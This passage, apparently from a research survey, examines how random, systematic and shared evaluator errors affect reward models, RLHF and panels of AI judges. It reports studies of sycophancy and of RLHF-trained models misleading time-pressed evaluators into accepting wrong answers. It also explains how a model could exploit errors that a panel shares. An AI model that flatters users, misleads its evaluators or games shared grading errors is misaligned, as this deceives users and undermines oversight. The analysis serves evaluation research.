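Evaluators also make more mistakes on some kinds of answers than on others. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied labels whose chance of being flipped varies from case to case but is equal for good and bad answers with the same features. If that chance is below one half for every kind of case, flipping doesn't change which label is more common for any of them, so a method that predicts the noisy labels optimally also predicts the true ones optimally.

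This guarantee covers only verdicts with a threshold of one half. Suppose a developer wants to approve code only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe. Code that just meets this standard gets 86% "yes" labels if evaluators flip 5% of their verdicts, but 66% if they flip 30%, so the developer would need to know the flip rate for each kind of code to set the correct threshold. Different flip rates can also reverse rankings. A program that is 90% likely to be safe gets 58% "yes" labels if evaluators flip 40% of their verdicts on programs like it, while one that is 70% likely to be safe gets 68% if they flip only 5%.

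Menon and colleagues proved that label flips preserve rankings if they are most common on the most ambiguous cases and become rarer as cases get clearer. The proof also requires a condition on how the flip rates for good and bad cases differ. In one of their experiments, a model learned to tell handwritten sixes from sevens with flips concentrated on the digits that were hardest to tell apart. It was about 99% accurate even though 16% of the training labels were wrong.

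When flip rates depend on both the case and the true verdict, close calls are the easiest to reverse. Cannings and colleagues showed that if ρ₀ and ρ₁ for a kind of case add up to less than 1, the majority verdict survives exactly when

(ρ₁ − ρ₀) / [(2p − 1)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)] < 1

When answers are certain to be good, the condition fails only if evaluators reject at least half of them. When answers are 60% likely to be good, it fails if evaluators reject 20% of the good ones and accept 5% of the bad ones, because the labels are then evenly split.

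Systematic errors can even help a student learn. If 60% of the answers of some kind are good, and evaluators accept enough of the bad ones to raise the acceptance rate to 70%, the majority verdict stays the same but the rate is twice as far from one half. The student then needs only about a quarter as many labels to learn that verdict. Cannings and colleagues believe they gave the first formal proof that label noise can improve a classifier. The noise in their proof is systematic because it pushes labels towards the more likely verdict.

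### Two evaluators with the same accuracy

Suppose answers fall into many types that a student can recognise, and all answers of one type deserve the same verdict. One evaluator flips 20% of its verdicts at random. Another is always wrong about a recognisable fifth of the types and always right about the rest. Both mislabel 20% of answers. If good and bad answers are equally common in every part of the data, both evaluators also have a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, so they score the same on the usual measures of accuracy. The table gives the error rate of a student that adopts the majority label for each type.

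| Labels per type | Student's error with random flips | Student's error with one fifth always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% |

Less extreme errors can also be permanent. If the evaluator mislabels 60% of the answers in the bad fifth and 10% elsewhere, its overall error rate is still 20%, and with enough labels the student still gets the whole fifth wrong. If it mislabels 45% in the bad fifth and 13.75% elsewhere, the overall rate is again 20%, but with enough labels the student's error falls to zero.

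The result also depends on the student. If it can't recognise the bad fifth, the wrong labels are scattered among right ones and a majority vote removes them. If a student samples its verdicts in proportion to the labels, as a language model can, instead of always choosing the more likely one, it would be wrong 20% of the time with either evaluator.

Zhu and colleagues turned the contrast into a general theorem. For each case they compare the margin by which the noisy labels favour the correct verdict with the margin that clean labels would give:

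signal strength = (p̃ − ½)/(p − ½), or zero if this is negative

Here p̃ is the share of "yes" labels after errors. If labels flip purely at random with probability ρ, the signal strength is 1 − 2ρ everywhere. It is zero wherever the majority verdict is wrong. Let ε be the share of cases with a signal strength of κ or less. For yes/no labels, no method that learns from n noisy labels alone can guarantee an excess error below about ε/2 plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n). As n grows, the second term shrinks to zero, leaving a floor of about ε/2. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) had already found a worst-case floor proportional to the amount of noise.

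Zhu and colleagues also proved that ordinary training, which ignores the noise, has an excess error of at most ε plus a similar vanishing term. In the example with two evaluators, ε is 20% for the evaluator that is always wrong about one fifth of the inputs, so the theorems put the best guarantee between 10% and 20%. If the unreliable fifth were identified, a student could reach 10% by guessing at random there. Reversing the labels in that fifth would bring the error to zero, but the student can't learn from the labels that they need reversing.

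ε has to be measured for real evaluators. Zhu and colleagues estimated it for CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for small photographs in ten categories. In the noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong, but they conjecture that the most likely label is wrong for at most about 4% of images. A linear classifier trained on these labels was 95.7% accurate. This is good evidence that a high error rate can be nearly harmless. However, people can usually tell a cat from a truck when they pay attention, whereas evaluators of a stronger model may be unable to tell good work from bad.

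The number of categories also matters. With ten categories, errors can spread over nine wrong answers, so the correct label can still be the most common one even if almost 90% of labels are wrong. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so that answer becomes the most common label once more than 50% of labels are wrong.

### An early test with massive noise

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration, in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, of how much random label noise neural networks can tolerate. They added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, so only about 11% of the labels were right, compared with 10% by chance. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, still recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. A perceptron, the simplest kind of network, reached about 40%.

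To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000. The correct label's lead over each wrong one fell from 1/11 to 1/51, which should increase the number of labels needed 21-fold under the inverse-square rule.

In experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, the label noise could depend on the digit but not on the particular image. When they skewed the noise towards certain wrong digits, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. They did not test noise that made a wrong label the most frequent for some recognisable group of images. Their results therefore support the claim that random noise averages out, but don't show how networks respond to errors that a majority vote would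 not correct.

### Noise in pairwise comparisons

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a reward model on pairwise comparisons is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' scores. Any harshness that applies equally to both answers therefore cancels out.

Developers can also neutralise a preference for whichever answer comes first by randomly swapping the order of the answers in each pair. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if the two possible verdicts have different error rates, this turns the errors into symmetric flips at the average rate. For example, a grader who errs in 10% of pairs when the first answer is better and 30% when the second is better then flips 20% of verdicts, whichever answer is better. Nishimori and colleagues propose the same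 fix for an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's. But swapping does not hide which model wrote an answer. If GPT-4's style is recognisable, the errors still depend on which answers are being compared, and a reward model can learn the favouritism.

Symmetric noise shrinks the gaps between scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, when raters become uniformly less sensitive to quality, every gap is divided by a constant called the temperature. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of doubling the temperature, which halves every gap. Raters who chose the better answer of a pair 90% of the time would then choose it 75% of the time.

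Flipping a fixed share ρ of verdicts shrinks large inferred gaps between two answers more than small ones. If the better answer wins with probability q before the flips, it wins with probability (1 − 2ρ)q + ρ afterwards, which corresponds to a smaller gap.

| True gap | Better answer wins | Apparent gap, 10% flipped | Apparent gap, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.83 | 1.22 |
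| Unlimited | 100% | 2.20 | 1.39 |

If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores keep the true order. Uneven comparisons can change that order, because rater errors shrink the gaps between answers and the shrunken gaps no longer add up. Suppose raters flip 10% of verdicts. If answer A's true lead over C is 3 points, it will appear to be 1.83. If B leads D by 1.45 points and D leads C by the same amount, each lead will appear to be 1.09. If raters compare only these three pairs, B will appear to lead C by 2.18 points and therefore to be better than A, although B's true lead over C is only 2.9.

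Nishimori and colleagues proved that if a reward model ranks responses in the right order, the model trained with it will improve on its starting point, provided that training fully optimises the score minus the usual penalty for drifting from that point. Smaller gaps between scores make the improvement smaller, because halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

Reward models can still learn when random noise corrupts many of their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 80.4% when a quarter of its training labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2%, close to guessing, when all were. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how results change with the size of the reward model. When random preference noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, the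 trend across model sizes persisted with a slightly looser fit.

Errors in comparisons also tend to occur where they do the least harm. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) draws on psychology to simulate raters who make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and choosing the worse of two similar answers does little harm. These errors even provide information about the size of the gaps in quality. If raters always chose the better answer, their verdicts would give only the order of the answers.

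### Biased comparisons

A preference for some feature of the answers has a different effect. Suppose raters choose between two answers as if each answer's score were Y + 0.5Z, where Y is its quality and Z is its length in standard deviations. The probability that they prefer the first answer is then

1/(1 + e^(−(d + 0.5z)))

where d is the first answer's lead in quality and z is its lead in length. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, so a reward model can fit the raters' choices perfectly. With enough comparisons, it learns to give half a point for each standard deviation of length.

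An answer two standard deviations longer than an equally good one wins 73% of the time. It still wins 62% of the time when it is half a point worse, so the majority verdict on such pairs is wrong, and repeating the comparison only confirms it. Raters still pick the better answer more often than not when the quality gap is large enough to outweigh the effect of length, so they may look accurate on a set of easy pairs.

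Random noise weakens a bias of this kind only as much as it weakens the preference for quality. If the raters become less attentive and the temperature doubles, the weight on quality falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on length from 0.5 to 0.25, so two extra standard deviations of length still make up for one point of quality.

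## Systematic errors measured in human evaluators

The worked examples so far used invented biases, such as half a point for each standard deviation of length. Measured biases in human evaluators tend to be modest on average, but on some kinds of answers most evaluators are wrong. How much of a measured preference counts as error depends on whether evaluators have good reasons for it.

### Agreement with the user

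Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examines whether human feedback encourages it, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal.

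No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% is about a quarter of a point on the Bradley–Terry scale. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, although raters also rewarded truthfulness. In the earlier notation, this preference for matching beliefs is a systematic error that depends on a covariate.

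The regression may overstate the effect of agreement, because answers that agree with users are often true and GPT-4's ratings of truthfulness are a noisy control.

To separate agreement from truth, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sorted cases by whether the user's claim was valid. They rated how agreeable each answer was with an AI grader, which matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items. Their measure is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. They applied it to three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries.

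| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Some of the preference is legitimate, since an answer should agree with a user who is right. The worrying figure is the 23.4% in Chatbot Arena, where raters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. These raters were judging replies to their own messages, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to imagine they had written the request. That could explain the difference, but the datasets also contain different questions and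 answers. In Chatbot Arena the gap was larger for high-stakes claims (16.3%) than for low-stakes ones (7.8%), but in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9% and 12.5%).

Experiments on users are consistent with the Chatbot Arena result. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises studies in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. Evaluators may therefore be most biased towards agreement when the opinion in question is their own.

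### Length

The human preference for longer answers also looks small in the raw data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied 19,600 human-labelled examples from WebGPT, a project on answering questions at length, and 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by users' upvotes. In both datasets, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time.

*MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of AI models that converse in speech, found that human judges favoured longer responses by 12.9%, compared with 17.3% for AI judges. The human judges' preference for a response's position in the pair was only 1.8%. Any preference for position is an error, because the order in which people hear two responses can't make either one better. But favouring a longer response may not be an error, since it may contain more useful information, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

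To isolate the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into narrow length bands and compared reward scores within each band before and after RLHF. On WebGPT, only 2% of the increase in reward remained, so almost all of it came from longer answers. The same method left 27% of the increase on a set of machine-generated comparisons and 53% on the technical answers. These results show that the reward models scored longer answers higher, but not whether those higher scores were wrong. Testing that would require an independent measure of whether the extra length improved the answers. The size of the human preference for length is therefore better established than how much of that preference is error.

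### Confident tone

The evidence of error is stronger for tone, because Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied it and checked the raters' judgements. They told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the raters. They collected ratings of 1,500 outputs, including product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, a second marked specific errors and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type of error.

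Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers' own checks found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter. This is differential error, since the crowdworkers' ability to spot a mistake depended on the answer's tone. The comparison relies on the researchers' judgements, which they describe as not strictly unbiased.

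Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. That correlation alone does not show bias, because good answers might sound more confident or confident answers might seem better. AISI points out that non-experts can judge human experts partly by their tone, and asks whether AI models give similar signals. Relying on tone is reasonable if tone reflects knowledge, but it becomes a source of error when a developer can change the tone with one line of instructions.

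### Wrong answers that are hard to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accept wrong answers when they have little time. They gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers checked the freelancers' verdicts against those of readers without a time limit, and the students' verdicts against an average of 34 tests per problem.

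Before RLHF, evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers about passages and 30% of the wrong programs. After RLHF, they accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers and 48% of the wrong programs, although the models were hardly more accurate. Carelessness does not seem to explain this, because the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote more tests. When people accept most wrong answers, adding more people to a majority vote tends to make the verdict worse.

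In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the training experiment. They found that the code cut the passages so short that the model could not have answered 86–88% of the questions, and that the reward model never saw the passages. In one of the three set-ups, they supplied the full text, used a newer model and made other changes. Training then raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw its reward rise while its accuracy fell.

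The critique casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF produces persuasive wrong answers. It does less to undermine the finding that evaluators accepted most of the persuasive wrong answers they were shown, however those answers were produced. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

### Evaluators who know that the model is usually right

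People may also accept a wrong answer because they trust its source. Recchia and colleagues studied this in two experiments whose participants knew that a model was usually but not always right. The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Few participants could answer them unaided.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each and could consult GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. The model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have achieved by copying the model.

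The extended version of the paper reports 72 cases in which participants were right and the model was wrong. The model was wrong in 192 cases, so participants were right in about 38% of them. The overall accuracy implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. As judges of the model's answers, they therefore had a sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 38%. With those error rates, the measured difference in quality between two models would be about a fifth of its true size.

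Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more. When the model was wrong, those who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others, with no matching loss when it was right. Recchia and colleagues found this last result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication.

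The arguments seem to have worked by making people less deferential to the model. On average, participants who read them roughly tripled their odds on the model's answer after the conversation, while participants who did not read them increased theirs about fivefold. This caution made the readers' stated probabilities less accurate overall, because strongly trusting a model that is right 75% of the time improves accuracy on most questions.

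The model's inconsistency also helped participants overrule it. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one beforehand. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several queries, or both. A model that defended its mistakes consistently would give evaluators fewer chances to catch them.

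In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The lists did not help, as accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the listed questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

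Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it and more confident still after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Their explanations suggest that many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One decided that the AI must be correct because nothing had "specifically disputed the answer". A later group, paid $15 for each correct answer, showed the same pattern. Such errors are correlated with those of the model being evaluated.

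Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people talking to a model answered hard questions better than either did alone. In 399 of these conversations about questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Each extra turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and people who asked the model nothing did best.

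This pattern suggests that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy beats both the person and the model alone when each knows things the other doesn't, but it can't beat a model that knows everything the person knows. Alternatively, harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The reanalysis found no such pattern on a reading test where participants had no time to read the whole story, so such deference probably does not explain the gains there.

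### How much of the error is shared

Wen and colleagues found that people's ratings of programs had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the true verdict. If the truth were the only thing the raters had in common, their ratings would have a correlation of about 0.49², or 0.24, with each other. The remaining 0.39 or so must come from something else they share.

On this calculation, 24% of the variation in ratings reflects whether the program was correct, 39% is shared between raters for other reasons, and 37% is specific to each rater. Part of the shared 39% probably comes from the students' reliance on a few simple tests, which many faulty programs pass. Passing the two simplest tests predicted their ratings better than being correct did. Some of the 39% may also reflect a reasonable willingness to accept nearly correct programs, since a program that fails a single test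 is counted as wrong. These percentages are illustrative because they come from only ten raters and one task.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained with RLHF, depending on the task and the reward used in training.

The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues also suggests that much of the error is shared. The probability that participants gave to the right answer varied much more between questions than between people. The standard deviation in log-odds was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people, so the variance between questions was nearly nine times as large.

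Seeing a model's answer may make evaluators' errors more alike. Ten people who did the research without any AI help averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but the standard deviation of their scores was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among those who saw GPT-4's answer without the list of suggestions. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to this small group at random, but the result is what one would expect if GPT-4's answers replaced people's varied errors with shared ones.

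Disagreement specific to each rater is harder to interpret. Hosking and colleagues found that agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer but only 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. Both are questions of fact, so the gap probably reflects the effort of checking more than any difference in values. To separate momentary lapses from stable habits, researchers need to have the same people judge the same answers again, as Chew and colleagues did for language inference.

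Real differences in values are most plausible for moral claims. When such claims were invalid, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement and those in Community Alignment slightly disfavoured it, but the two groups also saw different answers and followed different procedures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put religious and value-based claims in a separate category from valid and invalid ones, to avoid treating every such difference as an error. None of these studies shows what share of disagreement comes from values.

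### What reward models learn from these labels

Reward models can show a much clearer bias than the labels that trained them. Singhal and colleagues tested reward models whose scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT and 0.55 on the technical answers, although the labels favored longer answers only slightly. Averaging out noise could produce this pattern without any amplification of the bias. Suppose a rater picks the longer answer 55% of the time and has no other consistent preference. A reward model trained on enough of this rater's choices will score answers by length alone.

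The WebGPT reward model's correlation with length nevertheless seems stronger than it needed to be to predict the human labels. One change to the model's training halved the correlation to 0.35, while its accuracy at predicting human choices rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation almost entirely, but accuracy fell to 53%. The original model had apparently learned little about human preferences beyond length and the features that usually accompany it.

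Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 for sycophancy on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure partly reflects a legitimate preference for fuller answers, because the brief corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time.

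Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Five people judged each pair. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their errors reflect how persuasive the false answers were rather than a preference for answers that agreed with their own views.

Preference training may still contribute little to the sycophancy of finished models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three open models after each stage of training, using three tests of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models were trained on example responses. Preference training increased it in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

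According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, Shapira and Benade showed that preference training can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the bias in the comparisons. Judging by the gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, training on Community Alignment should therefore encourage less sycophancy than training on Chatbot Arena.

Even accurate labels could teach a model to be sycophantic. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will rightly prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward. The model would then agree with mistaken users too, although no rater had rewarded that.

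## Errors that several evaluators share

If one evaluator is unreliable, an organisation can ask several and average their scores or take a majority vote. How much this helps depends on how often the evaluators make the same mistakes.

### What averaging removes

Suppose J evaluators score the same answers. Each evaluator's errors have variance σ², and the errors of two different evaluators have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, which here means J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides that total by J², so the variance of the panel's average error is

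σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

As the panel grows, the first term shrinks to zero and the second rises towards ρ, which leaves a floor of ρσ². If ρ is 0.25, even an unlimited panel has a quarter of the error variance of a single evaluator. Independent evaluators would have a variance of σ²/J, so J correlated evaluators are worth

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

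| Evaluators | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 4 | 2.3 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and remarked that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". For the students who rated programs for Wen and colleagues, the rough calculation in the previous section attributes 39% of the variation in ratings to shared error and 37% to error specific to each rater. The correlation between their errors is therefore about 0.51, so any number of such raters would be equivalent to at most two independent raters.

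The formula covers only errors that vary from answer to answer, so it leaves out any constant harshness or leniency that the evaluators share.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, which served as judges. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. On the main dataset the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. On RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44, equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation on the main dataset to 0.46.

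The majority verdict on that dataset was right 72% of the time. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, it was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if they voted independently. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

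Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli roughly estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to between 4 and 6 independent evaluators, so people seem to share fewer of their errors on this task than the judges do.

A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check labels for online shopping data, reports an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt. These are equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed every member. Kohli's panel only matched its best member on the main dataset and did worse than that member on the other three tests, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

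The effective number doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be, because it depends only on correlations between pairs of evaluators. Suppose three evaluators are each wrong on half of the questions, and no two of them have correlated errors. Under these conditions, if exactly one is wrong on three quarters of the questions and all three are wrong on the rest, a majority vote is right 75% of the time. If exactly two are wrong on three quarters of the questions and none is wrong on the rest, the vote is right 25% of the time.

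*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proved that pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models all fail together. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the observed rate comes from so few problems. On 79 science questions, at least one model always found the right answer when the questions were multiple-choice, but all of them failed on 10 when they had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often a whole panel fails on open-ended work.

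### Asking one model many times

Repeated judgements by one model are an extreme case of a panel of similar members. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models on whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three prompts. They calculated the correlation between repeated verdicts separately for correct and incorrect answers, so that the answers' actual correctness would not inflate it.

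On a benchmark where about half of the answers were correct, the correlation between a model's repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model under the standard prompt, the formula implies that doubling the number of verdicts from ten to twenty would raise the effective number of independent verdicts from 1.116 to 1.123. Treating ten verdicts as independent would typically make the reported standard error about 2.7 times too small. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's output, just as relabelling by the same person averages out lapses of attention, but most of the error in these verdicts recurred each time.

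### Why disagreement cannot reveal shared error

It is tempting to treat disagreement within a panel as a warning and agreement as reassurance. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that a panel's scores alone cannot show how much error its members share. Write evaluator j's score as Y + eⱼ, where eⱼ is that evaluator's error. Now take any function h of the answer, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error. The scores become

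(Y + h) + (eⱼ − h) = Y + eⱼ

which is what they were before. Suppose three graders give a long answer 7, 8 and 9. The answer may be worth 6, with errors of 1, 2 and 3. If h is 2 for long answers, the same scores describe an answer worth 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1. More graders of the same kind, or more long answers, would not help to decide between the two.

Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between evaluators. If the evaluators are equally harsh on average, the expected variance of their scores around the panel's average is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which falls as the correlation ρ rises. In a panel of nine with σ² = 1 and independent errors, the scores have a variance of 0.89 around their average, and the average has an error variance of 0.11. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance around the average falls tenfold to 0.09, so the panel looks more consistent, but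 the error variance of the average rises about eightfold to 0.91.

A model trained to score well with a panel of evaluators can learn to exploit any error they share, even if they agree closely. Detecting that error requires either information from outside the panel or an assumption about how the evaluators err. Another judge's scores are a poor substitute for the truth, because that judge's own noise looks like error that the whole panel shares.

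### Inferring accuracy from agreement

A common assumption is that evaluators err independently. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model relies on it to estimate each evaluator's accuracy without any true labels. The model assumes that every case has an unseen true label, that every evaluator has a fixed sensitivity and specificity, and that, given the true label, one evaluator's mistakes don't help predict another's. The usual fitting procedure starts with the majority vote and estimates each evaluator's error rates as if the majority were always right. It then recalculates the likely labels, giving more weight to evaluators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

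A simple case shows why agreement contains information about accuracy. Suppose half of the answers are good, and each evaluator is wrong equally often on good and bad ones. Let a be the share of an evaluator's verdicts that are right minus the share that are wrong, so a is 0.8 for someone who is right 90% of the time. If errors are independent, the rate at which evaluators 1 and 2 agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, equals a₁a₂. Three evaluators give three such products, and

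a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃)/(a₂a₃)

If three evaluators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the first and second will agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The formula recovers all three accuracies from those agreement rates.

Now suppose that the second and third evaluators share some of their mistakes, so that both are wrong on 15% of answers instead of 6%. Each is as accurate as before, but the two now agree on 80% of answers.

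| Evaluator | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 82% |

When two of three evaluators make the same mistakes, the most accurate evaluator can appear to be the least accurate, because it disagrees with the other two when they are wrong. If the shared mistakes are equally common on good and bad answers, the model fits the verdicts perfectly, so the problem can't be detected from the data.

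The same kind of failure occurs with real judges. Zhang and Martinez fitted a model of this type to repeated verdicts in 42 settings, which differed in the judge, the prompt and the difficulty of the benchmark. In all 42, the model underestimated the total error rate (the sum of the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates), with a median shortfall of 0.31. Their own version adds a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts, which reduced the median error to 0.13. It still requires the judge to accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones, which the judge did not do in seven of the settings. It is also inaccurate when the correlation is very high. In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate after ten verdicts was too low by 0.22 with the original model and by 0.19 with the new one.

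On Kohli's main dataset, labels from the Dawid–Skene model were right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than the plain majority vote. Weighting the judges by their true accuracy, which requires reference answers, improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over the majority vote.

### When two evaluators accept the same mistake

With yes/no verdicts, the most dangerous case is a wrong answer that every evaluator accepts, because nobody objects to it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Suppose two evaluators accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the wrong answers, and the correlation between these mistakes is ρ. The covariance of two yes/no events is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. It also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, so the probability that both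 evaluators accept a wrong answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

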